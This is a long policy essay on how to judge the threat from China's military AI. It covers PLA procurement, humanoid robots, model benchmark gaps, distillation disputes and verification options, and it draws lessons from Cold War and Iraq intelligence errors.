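The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Beijing's military parade in September 2025 focused on uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. A parade shows which machines exist, at least as shells, and which ones the leadership wants foreigners to notice, but it cannot show what the software does.

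The Pentagon's December 2025 report describes the AI features on show at the 2024 Zhuhai air show as either "aspirational" claims about the future or modest functions for narrow tasks. Several Chinese uncrewed systems were said to use AI for navigation and coordination, but they generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, pilot them remotely or supply extensive inputs. The PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for "intelligentized" warfare, meaning warfare with AI throughout the force. The assessment is restrained, even though the department asks Congress for money to counter the PLA. But the report mostly describes 2024, and the software may have changed a good deal since then.

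Exercises show more than parades because units have to operate the equipment together. During the PLA's one-day exercise around Taiwan in October 2024, the Pentagon counted about 153 aircraft entering Taiwan's air defence identification zone and 14 Chinese navy ships. No equivalent count exists for the software in the command centre. The Pentagon says AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in PLA training, but gives no figure. Analysts can at least watch drones use a runway. In December 2024 observers saw a WZ-9 operating intermittently from a base in the South China Sea, and the Pentagon concluded the drone was "semi-operational".

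Foreign military personnel who encounter the PLA are another source of evidence. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, drew on accounts by naval, air force and army personnel from countries including Japan, India, the Philippines and Taiwan. A ship's captain can judge how well a Chinese crew handles its vessel, but will struggle to tell whether an algorithm advised the crew. A well-rehearsed drill can also make a brittle system look dependable.

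Combat is the most demanding test of military AI, but the PLA has not fought a war in decades. Even in Ukraine, observers may credit AI with a strike that a human pilot carried out, or generalise from success against an unprepared unit. Analysts who wait for combat evidence will also recognise advances late. Cyber operations are a partial exception. States conduct them in peacetime and investigators can study the traces, so outsiders have evidence of actual use. The Pentagon reports that Chinese state-affiliated hackers have already used AI to inform network reconnaissance, help deceive users and refine their commands.

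### The humanoid robots, stage by stage

Reuters' September 2026 investigation of Chinese humanoids is a good test of these indicators because Baptista used nearly all of them. Its documents cover different stages on the way from laboratory to combat unit.

The research on military humanoids is well documented. In 2024 NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences held a forum with a session on military uses of humanoids. In June 2025 NUDT ran a student competition in which robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. In another event, they checked identities and patrolled a base. The university described the competition partly as a proving ground for humanoids to "move toward the battlefield". The building-assault study followed in August 2025.

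Prototypes can also be observed. In August 2026 Norinco published material on Fuxi, a full-size humanoid robot that it says can stand sentry, patrol and carry out reconnaissance. An operator can control Fuxi remotely, which avoids what many roboticists consider the hardest problem, getting the machine to decide for itself. Fuxi may therefore be less of an advance in AI than it looks. The footage that Chinese state television broadcast in December shows another staged demonstration.

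There is less evidence at the procurement stage. The PLA's May 2025 tender was for a single humanoid robot, with installation and technical training. A notice that September was for a perception and manipulation system for humanoids and listed an NUDT email address as the contact. The third document is the budget for collecting training data. These look like purchases for studying robots. An army preparing to equip a brigade would order dozens of them, with spare parts and repair contracts, and Baptista reports no such order.

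Baptista found no armed humanoid in an operational unit. How much this tells us about the later stages depends on whether Reuters would have seen one if it were there. Chinese state media have published pictures of armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills, so the PLA does not hide every weapon of this kind. The lack of similar pictures of humanoids is therefore some reason to think that units do not have them, but it is far from proof, because the PLA chooses what to release.

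The size of a rival's civilian humanoid robot industry can easily cause false alarms. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, mainly for training centres, laboratories, logistics and manufacturing, and that in Chinese factories they are still only half as efficient as people, so an army could buy thousands now and gain very little.

The PLA may also choose other kinds of robot over humanoids. Juo-Min Chou, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple reconnaissance or supply. An analyst who watches for humanoids could correctly predict that the PLA will never field them and still miss the other robots it fields. The documents so far describe an early-stage research programme and do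 not show that the PLA has decided to build a humanoid force.

### Doubts in Chinese military writing

Chinese military authors often describe their country's AI as less impressive than it appears in foreign headlines. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that humanoid robots had unresolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. Wang expected them to "stream onto the battlefield" only after technical breakthroughs, lower costs and industrial-scale production.

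The doubts are greater about using AI in command. Sam Bresnick, in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. Many worried that the PLA lacked good military data and secure networks, and that commanders could not trust systems whose reasoning they could not inspect. Probasco and colleagues nonetheless found many requests for decision-support systems, and suggest that the PLA hopes these will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But an officer who lacks judgement is less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

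These articles were written for colleagues, so they are more credible than a reassurance to foreigners, such as the defence ministry's statement in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control. But an engineer who describes a weakness may be asking for money to fix it, and the PLA may have fixed some of the weaknesses since. The articles are better evidence of why the move from procurement to integration is slow than of any decision to hold back.

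### How far behind are Chinese models?

Civilian benchmark scores are the most precise numbers in this debate. Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). The results differ partly because Raschka measured general performance and Epoch measured only cybersecurity. Neither measurement covers models that laboratories have not released.

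A three-month gap between civilian models does not mean that the PLA is three months behind the US military. A benchmark measures how well a model answers test questions. A military system also needs sensor data, communications that survive jamming, and trained operators. According to the Pentagon's own report, Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024, but most of the uncrewed systems China advertised still needed a good deal of human help.

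Militaries do not always use the best model available. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to run versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Adoption matters at least as much as model quality. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial AI to millions of its staff, starting with Google's Gemini. The first reviews were mixed. A country that fits slightly worse models into its forces sooner could get more military use out of them than a country that keeps better models for office work.

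Benchmark scores indicate a rough upper limit on some military abilities. If no known Chinese model can find a certain kind of software flaw, PLA hackers are unlikely to have one that can, unless a laboratory is hiding it. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, rather than the government, build China's most capable models. The gap between civilian models is therefore a better guide to military ability in cyber operations, where the model does much of the work itself, than in drones or robots.

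Governments also disagree about why the gap is so small. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). CSET's *Reports* include a translation of a press release in which the Chinese government rejects such accusations. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

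How much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up matters more for forecasts than for estimates of present capability. A Chinese model that can break into a network is just as dangerous however it learned to do so. But if distillation explains most of the catching up, Chinese models should fall further behind when American companies block it, and they will find it hard to take the lead. If it explains only a little, the small gap reflects Chinese research, and blocking access would change less than Washington hopes. Nobody outside the companies can easily separate the two, because a model trained partly on American outputs may also contain original work. Distillation doesn't show a military purpose in either case, since commercial developers use it to save money.

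### Telling military from civilian AI

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer an explanation of why some technologies are much harder to judge than others. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into both military organisations and the civilian economy.

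Arms control is harder when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, because inspectors have to examine them closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, close examination exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. States are therefore least likely to cooperate when both conditions hold. Battle tanks are easier to control because they don't resemble civilian vehicles and few businesses own them.

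In general, military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is highly integrated across both sectors. The same DeepSeek model can translate a customer's email or intercepted messages, and a satellite photograph of the building where it runs would look identical in either case. Private firms make up most of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers, and the Pentagon gives its staff the same families of models that American consumers use. Because military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, most indicators will be nearly as common in harmless cases as in threatening ones, which makes them weak evidence.

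"AI" covers systems that differ on both variables, however. A humanoid robot carrying a rifle in an infantry company is easy to recognise, and factories don't use armed robots. A swarm of armed drones is similar, although the software that coordinates it may also run light shows. Decision-support and hacking tools are the hardest to identify, because they have no distinctive hardware and can change purpose with a new prompt or new data. An army could adopt them without buying anything a foreign analyst would recognise as a weapon.

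## What could show that an advance is not threatening

A government that presumes a threat should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. If nothing could, collecting more intelligence will not correct a mistaken presumption. Choosing that evidence is difficult because the rival usually has to show that something does not exist.

### Proving an absence

Finding one hidden laboratory can prove that a weapons programme exists, but proving that there is none would require searching everywhere it could be, and a sceptic can always suggest another place. A search that finds nothing can still make a programme improbable. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a programme, and that a search would detect it four times out of five if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability drops to about 17%. A second, independent search that finds nothing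 lowers it to below 4%, which is under even the lower action threshold in the worked example. Further searches that find nothing would reduce the probability but never to zero, so no rival can satisfy a government that demands certainty.

A second search adds much only if it could find what the first one missed, so inspectors who return to the same buildings learn little. AI is also harder to search for than missiles, because a model fits on a few disks.

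A fair test would name the suspected capability precisely enough for analysts to look for it, such as armed humanoids in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command rather than "military AI". The government would write down where it will look and for how long, how likely it is to find the capability if it exists, and which results would lower its estimate of the threat. It would also state what it will do if its estimate falls, such as lifting a restriction, because a rival has little reason to cooperate if it gains nothing. The test must also be one that a harmless rival can pass. Exporters face a smaller version of the problem of proving a negative when they certify that a buyer is civilian, since they have to vouch for what the buyer will not do.

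### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 the director of central intelligence let a group of outsiders, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, spend twelve weeks re-examining the evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The team's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held.

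One of the report's ten papers on Soviet weapons dealt with anti-submarine warfare. The Soviet navy had to find American missile submarines before it could attack them. Navies mostly find submarines by sound, but Soviet sonar was poor, and since the mid-1960s Moscow had invested heavily in non-acoustic methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its effect on the magnetic field. The agencies judged that the Soviets had little chance of detecting and tracking submarines in the open ocean within ten years, although they admitted knowing too little about Soviet basic research.

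Team B drew a different conclusion from the same evidence, suggesting that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more within a few years. Given the size of the investment, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". A simpler explanation was that the research had not yet worked.

Team B's reasoning is partly right, because finding no evidence of a weapon can make a hidden weapon more likely. But it also makes it less likely that the weapon exists at all. Suppose analysts begin with a 60% chance that the research fails, a 30% chance that it produces a system they would notice, and a 10% chance that it produces one they would not. If they notice nothing, they can rule out the 30%. The chance of a hidden system then rises from 10% to about 14%, while the chance of any working system falls from 40% to the same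 14%.

The paper ended more cautiously, saying that Soviet success could not be forecast with any assurance, only that its probability was above zero, and asking for a review by scientists with no stake in the result. It also reasonably criticized the agencies for making a firm ten-year forecast about a field they admitted they understood poorly. The Soviets did develop a wake detector and fit it to attack submarines, according to GeoGarage (2017), which draws on declassified intelligence. But following a wake is much easier than finding a missile submarine somewhere in an ocean, and American intelligence had concluded in 1974 that such methods were unlikely to work at long range. According to a later press clipping in CIA files, many experts still thought the missile submarines safe for the foreseeable future.

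In the rest of the report, Team B left Moscow few ways to look harmless. It attributed Soviet caution to an unfavourable balance of power, and expected bolder behaviour once the balance improved. It regarded détente and arms control talks as ways of competing with the United States. Either aggression or restraint would therefore have confirmed its view of Soviet aims. Team B did mention one observation that might have counted against that view, a cut in the military budget to raise living standards, but saw no evidence that Soviet leaders were ready to make one.

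Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that foreign leaders think as American ones would. Agencies that had overestimated Soviet forces during the "missile gap" around 1960 had also underestimated them by 1976. A source who had seen the 1970 Soviet military budget reported a figure twice the American estimate. But the scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, found in retrospect that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms were wrong. Team B had replaced the agencies' presumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans with one that was at least as hard to test.

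### Iraq's missing records

On 8 November 2002, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which required Iraq to account for its weapons. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reproduces the text. The Council found Iraq in breach of obligations dating from the 1991 ceasefire and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to declare all its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, including those it called civilian, and had to give inspectors unrestricted access. False statements or omissions, together with any failure to cooperate, would be a further breach.

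The Council had good reason to put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, obstructed earlier inspectors and stopped cooperating with them altogether in 1998. Iraq submitted some 12,000 pages in December 2002. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that most of those pages reprinted earlier documents. Iraqi officials wanted the presumption of innocence, but Blix said that "presumptions do not solve the problem" and declined to presume either that Iraq had banned weapons or that it had none.

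Blix nevertheless left the burden of proof with Iraq. So did the American ambassador, John Negroponte, who said in UN News' *Security Council voices full backing for work of UN arms inspectors in Iraq* (2003) that Iraq, not the inspectors, was responsible for providing verifiable evidence of disarmament. If Iraq produced no evidence, Blix could report a weapon as "unaccounted for" and keep looking, but a government deciding whether to invade could not leave the question open.

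By mid-February the inspectors had made more than 400 visits to over 300 sites, all without notice. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix reported that they had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared and destroyed. They had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results so far matched Iraq's declarations. They did find clear violations in Iraq's missile programme. The Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq had rebuilt banned equipment for making missile motors and imported 380 missile engines in breach of a UN resolution.

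The gaps in Iraq's records worried governments more than anything the inspectors found. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000 dropped between 1983 and 1988. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but had no convincing evidence. Blix warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that the unaccounted-for weapons existed. Negroponte considered the omissions in the declaration a deliberate attempt to deceive. According to VOA, he also cited twelve undeclared warheads and 3,000 pages of documents that inspectors had found in a scientist's home.

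Iraq could not easily have filled these gaps. It suggested ways to measure the anthrax and chemicals it had poured into the ground years earlier, but the inspectors doubted these would work. It also named 83 people who, it said, had helped destroy chemical weapons in 1991. Blix thought interviewing them would be useful, but it would have taken time, and on 7 March he told the Council that he needed months. At the same meeting, according to a United Nations summary, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors left later that month, before the invasion. In UN News' *Probe for Iraqi weapons should have continued*, Blix says that it was not reasonable to end inspections after three and a half months.

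American analysts had made the same error in private, as the presidential WMD Commission described in its *Case Study*. After the 1991 war, they discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far more advanced than any intelligence service had thought. They then assumed that Iraq was still hiding weapons. The commission considered this a reasonable hypothesis, but found that over time it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as further proof of concealment.

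For example, most agencies believed Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But when Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

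After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. It also found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991, and that the tubes were most probably for 81-millimetre rockets. However, the group judged that Saddam Hussein meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. The estimate of intent in Singer's formula had therefore been partly right, although the estimate of capability was badly wrong.

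According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), the Iraq Survey Group had more than 1,200 experts and could go anywhere in the occupied country. Its head, Charles Duelfer, still told the Senate that he could not definitively answer some questions about retained weapons stocks, although RFE/RL reports that he judged there were none. If Washington had insisted on certainty, Iraq could not have provided it, even under occupation.

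Iraq was partly to blame for the doubts about its weapons, because it had destroyed them in secret and could not document what it had done. Hans Blix, who led UN weapons inspections in Iraq, held up South Africa as the better example, because it gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and then cooperated with inspectors for two years. An army that scraps an AI weapon would also need to keep records and let outsiders see them. But Iraq had to account for its weapons because it had lost a war and accepted inspection as a condition of peace, and China and the United States have no comparable duty.

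### Can a government know what its rival intends?

A presumption of threat is about a rival's intentions as well as the weapons that inspectors look for. Sebastian Rosato, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), argues that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about one another's intentions, because these exist in the minds of a few leaders who have reasons to conceal them. Rosato examines the usual clues, including a state's political system, military posture and past conduct, and finds each compatible with both peaceful and aggressive aims. Future intentions are even harder to know, because leaders and circumstances change.

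Charles Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), and Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), think a state can learn about a rival's intentions from costly signals. A costly signal is an action that would set back a state with hostile plans much more than a state without them. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and cut conventional forces. A Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those forces, so Western governments had reason to revise their view of him.

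Rosato disagrees with Glaser and Kydd less than it seems. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is hostile, and the rival does something that 60% of peaceful states would do but only 10% of hostile ones. The probability of hostility falls to about 14%. Rosato would be right that the government is still far from confident that its rival is peaceful, and Glaser and Kydd would be right that a rational observer should revise its estimate substantially. The government should stand down if its action threshold is 20%, but not if it is 4.8%. Rosato's point about the future is harder to answer, because a weapon may outlast the leader who built it for defence.

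In military AI, China could send such a signal by basing the vehicles that launch its drone swarms far inland, where American satellites could count them. China would lose some response time if it wanted the vehicles only for defence, but it would lose the element of surprise if it planned a surprise attack on Taiwan, because it would have to move them to the coast in full view. By contrast, the Chinese defence ministry gave up nothing when it said in March 2026 that AI weapons should stay under human control, and a government planning an attack could have said the same.

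### What monitoring gives away

States can also offer verification, which means letting others check by inspection, monitoring or technical means that they are doing what they say. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle is that monitoring close enough to catch cheating may also show an attacker where the weapons are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can catch cheating without revealing too much. If no such level exists, even a state that has no wish to cheat will refuse.

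In January 2003 Iraq would not guarantee the safety of a U-2 surveillance plane working for the UN weapons inspectors unless the inspectors met extra conditions. It also publicly accused them of asking questions on behalf of intelligence services, an accusation that Hans Blix, who led the inspections, rejected. But Iraq expected American bombing and had reason to keep American-built spy planes away from its military sites whether or not it was hiding anything, so its reluctance was poor evidence of guilt.

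For AI, the least intrusive option is for governments to declare their large data centres, including location, power supply and number of chips. Rivals could compare the list with satellite images, so leaving out a very large site would be risky. Rivals could find out most of this information anyway, though the list would make it easier for them to choose targets. A declaration would prove little about what the chips are used for.

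Chip accounting would track processors and use spot checks to confirm that they are where their owners say. This could limit how much computing power a country could secretly use to train the largest models, but it would work badly for the small orders that armies often place. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s could have hidden them, because so few chips would fall within the margin of error of a national total. An adversary could also use full accounts to learn which suppliers to cut off or sabotage.

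Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more about what the chips are doing, but they would be close to model weights, intelligence files and perhaps war plans. They would also find it hard to tell military software from civilian. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, adds in a reply to Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that an observer can seldom tell which military drones use AI. An inspector might therefore have to look at nearly everything, which few armies would allow.

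Nuclear inspectors once faced a similar problem with two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned by treaty. They told the missiles apart by measuring neutron emissions, which required no disassembly and revealed little else. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and know of no equivalent for AI. Researchers' methods for studying what happens inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept as conclusive.

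The last option is to invite foreign observers to a test. They could see whether a swarm waits for a person to approve each target, but the host would choose the scenario and could load different software the next day. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also replied to Sisson, writes that in many systems people only give formal approval and have little real chance to intervene. Observers would need to see an operator reject targets under time pressure, in numbers the observers had not announced beforehand. The observers would then also learn how fast the swarm works and perhaps how to jam it.

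### What is feasible now

In recent studies, researchers are more hopeful about future methods of AI verification than about those available now. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), conclude that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways. These include security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The study covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so even if all six methods succeeded, an army could still run a modest model on a drone or a laptop undetected.

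Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for arms control on military AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limiting weapons. Kahl likewise expects verifiable agreements on AI in military systems to be difficult, but thinks governments could make some uses more transparent. Governments could now declare facilities, announce exercises and report accidents, but they do not yet have a way that both would trust to show one another what a military model will do.

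### Confidence-building proposals

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on military AI since October 2019. The South China Morning Post reports that the early rounds covered off-limits targets and data for AI weapons. The two teams also wrote parallel glossaries, and Brookings's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American definitions. A glossary may prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it isn't evidence of what either army has built.

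In the same exchange with Sisson, Kahl proposes that the two governments announce military exercises involving AI, such as those with drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. The announcements would provide some evidence because analysts could check them by satellite. If China gave notice of twenty exercises and American analysts saw the same twenty, a large unannounced one would stand out. Its missing notice would be informative, unlike most gaps in the present record. The measure would still not reveal anything the PLA rehearsed indoors or in simulation.

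Kahl also suggests exchanging the principles and documented procedures by which each side tests military AI, but not the code. These documents could show whether an army takes reliability seriously, but an army could write good procedures and ignore them. A third proposal is for each side to promise that a human will authorise any use of weapons during routine encounters between their ships and aircraft. The other side could not see whether a person or a program had made the decision. The same applies to the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both promises may make war less likely, but they are weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because a hostile government could make them without giving up much.

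Xiao (2025), also of Tsinghua, calls rebuilding basic mutual trust the "only viable path forward" and proposes red lines and cooperation on AI safety. Blix, by contrast, told the Security Council that inspection was designed to lead to trust and did not depend on it. A government that presumes a threat is unlikely to grant trust first, so proposals it can check, such as announcing exercises, are better suited to persuading it.

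On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'* that Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a major global convention unlikely in the short term.

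The decision itself is almost no evidence about any army's plans, since a state can negotiate while building the weapons under discussion. Its value will depend on the definitions the experts choose. If they describe a banned weapon by features that an outsider can observe, such as a launcher or the absence of a communications link to an operator, analysts will know what to look for and governments what they have to show. If they settle for "meaningful human control" without a way to demonstrate it, each side can declare itself compliant and its rival can keep presuming that it is not.

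## When past assessments of rivals' weapons were too high or too low

During the Cold War, American intelligence officers often deliberately leaned toward the worst case. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, Garthoff explains that they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. This is the argument for a low action threshold. Many of their estimates are now public, and historians who compare them with the weapons the Soviet Union turned out to have can see large errors in both directions, sometimes from the same agencies within a few years.

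### The German atomic bomb

When the United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic programme, officials presumed that Germany was well ahead, according to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence. Their evidence was mostly circumstantial. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working on it for the German government.

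Germany in fact had no bomb and lagged far behind even in reactor research. The false alarm helped drive the United States to build an atomic bomb in a hurry, so how harmful the error was depends on what one thinks of that bomb. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, corrected the error in November 1944. In Strasbourg it found papers that its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence", as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Alsos teams also captured most of the key German scientists, along with stores of uranium ore and thousands of research documents, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*.

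Even a modest probability of a German bomb justified starting the project, because such a bomb would have been a catastrophe and research harmed nobody in the meantime. But the project continued after the reason for starting it disappeared, and the first American test took place eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg.

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American agencies presumed that the Soviet Union was rushing to build heavy bombers that could reach North America. Their most striking evidence came from an air display in 1955. The same ten M-4 bombers, which NATO called Bisons, apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20, and since some aircraft are always under repair, analysts inferred a fleet of up to 40. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes the deception and reproduces the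 national estimate of March 1956, which forecast 400 Bisons and 300 of another heavy bomber, the Bear, by mid-1959.

The air display accounts for only part of that forecast. The foreword acknowledges that current evidence was incomplete and that the forecast also relied on judgements of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. The forecast assumed that those leaders would consider it "mandatory" to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces, and would therefore devote a substantial effort to long-range bombers.

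The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. Garthoff puts the most it ever fielded at 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers, so the forecast of 700 was nearly five times the actual peak. The forecasts for aerial refuelling tankers were even less accurate. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 by 1959, but the Soviet Air Force acquired about 70.

The error set off a public outcry but cost less than it might have, because American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. Their photographs of nine long-range bomber bases that July showed no Bisons. Because of those pictures, the White House refused Air Force requests for additional B-52s, according to *Metz, France*, an online military history. The White House could not reveal its source, so the argument in Congress continued. The estimates took longer to come down.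 According to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, the agencies forecast in 1957 that the Soviets would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, and a year later they lowered that forecast to 100 to 200.

### The missile gap

As fears of a bomber gap faded, officials began to presume that the Soviet Union would deploy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. This time the Soviet Union had made clear advances, testing an ICBM in August 1957 and launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of such missiles. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact in June 1959.

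The table shows how many operational launchers the agencies expected. The earliest figure comes from Garthoff, and the last forecast comes from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | no forecast |
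| February 1960 | 140–200 (Air Force 185) | 350–450 (Air Force 640) |
| August 1960 | — | 400 (Army and Navy 200, Air Force 700) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 (Air Force at least 120) | 150–300 (Air Force 550) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force about 250) |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The Soviet Union had decided to deploy only a handful of SS-6 missiles, its first ICBMs. The SS-6 worked well as a space rocket, but it was huge, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders preferred to wait for a smaller model. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continuing and assumed that the Soviet military would deploy what it was testing.

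US analysts also had evidence against a large Soviet missile force. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that building 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. U-2s had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so a few hidden sites were possible, but an effort of that size should have left signs elsewhere. Air Force intelligence concluded that the collectors were missing the evidence. When a Soviet officer's reports later contradicted the forecasts, Inlow recognised that the evidence for production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

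The controversy led immediately to the end of U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 as he flew to photograph suspected missile sites. His pictures would have helped settle the argument. The effect on American arms is harder to measure. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the White House aide Carl Kaysen questioned whether the planned American missile force was based on an exaggerated estimate, but he had little success, and the administration settled on 1,200 ICBMs. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it, and blames the shock of Soviet advances and public comparisons with American plans. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though politicians did use the estimates to their advantage.

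U.S. intelligence lowered its estimates of Soviet missile launchers in 1961. Satellites had photographed far more territory than the U-2 had, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had called the missile gap a hoax. The September estimate was still at least twice the actual number of launchers, but its forecast for 1963 was right.

During the same years, the same agencies badly underestimated the number of missiles aimed at Europe. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. Garthoff attributes this to American analysts' preoccupation with intercontinental war. Soviet planners worried more about the nuclear forces that NATO kept close to their borders. The agencies seem to have assumed that the Soviet Union wanted the kind of force the United States would have wanted. Simply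 assuming the worst would have inflated both forecasts.

### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

After World War II, American analysts presumed that the Soviet Union was still years away from an atomic bomb. An official 1948 estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, called mid-1950 the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. Its evidence included discussions with geologists and a report that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed" by a lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The drafters conceded they could not determine the project's exact status.

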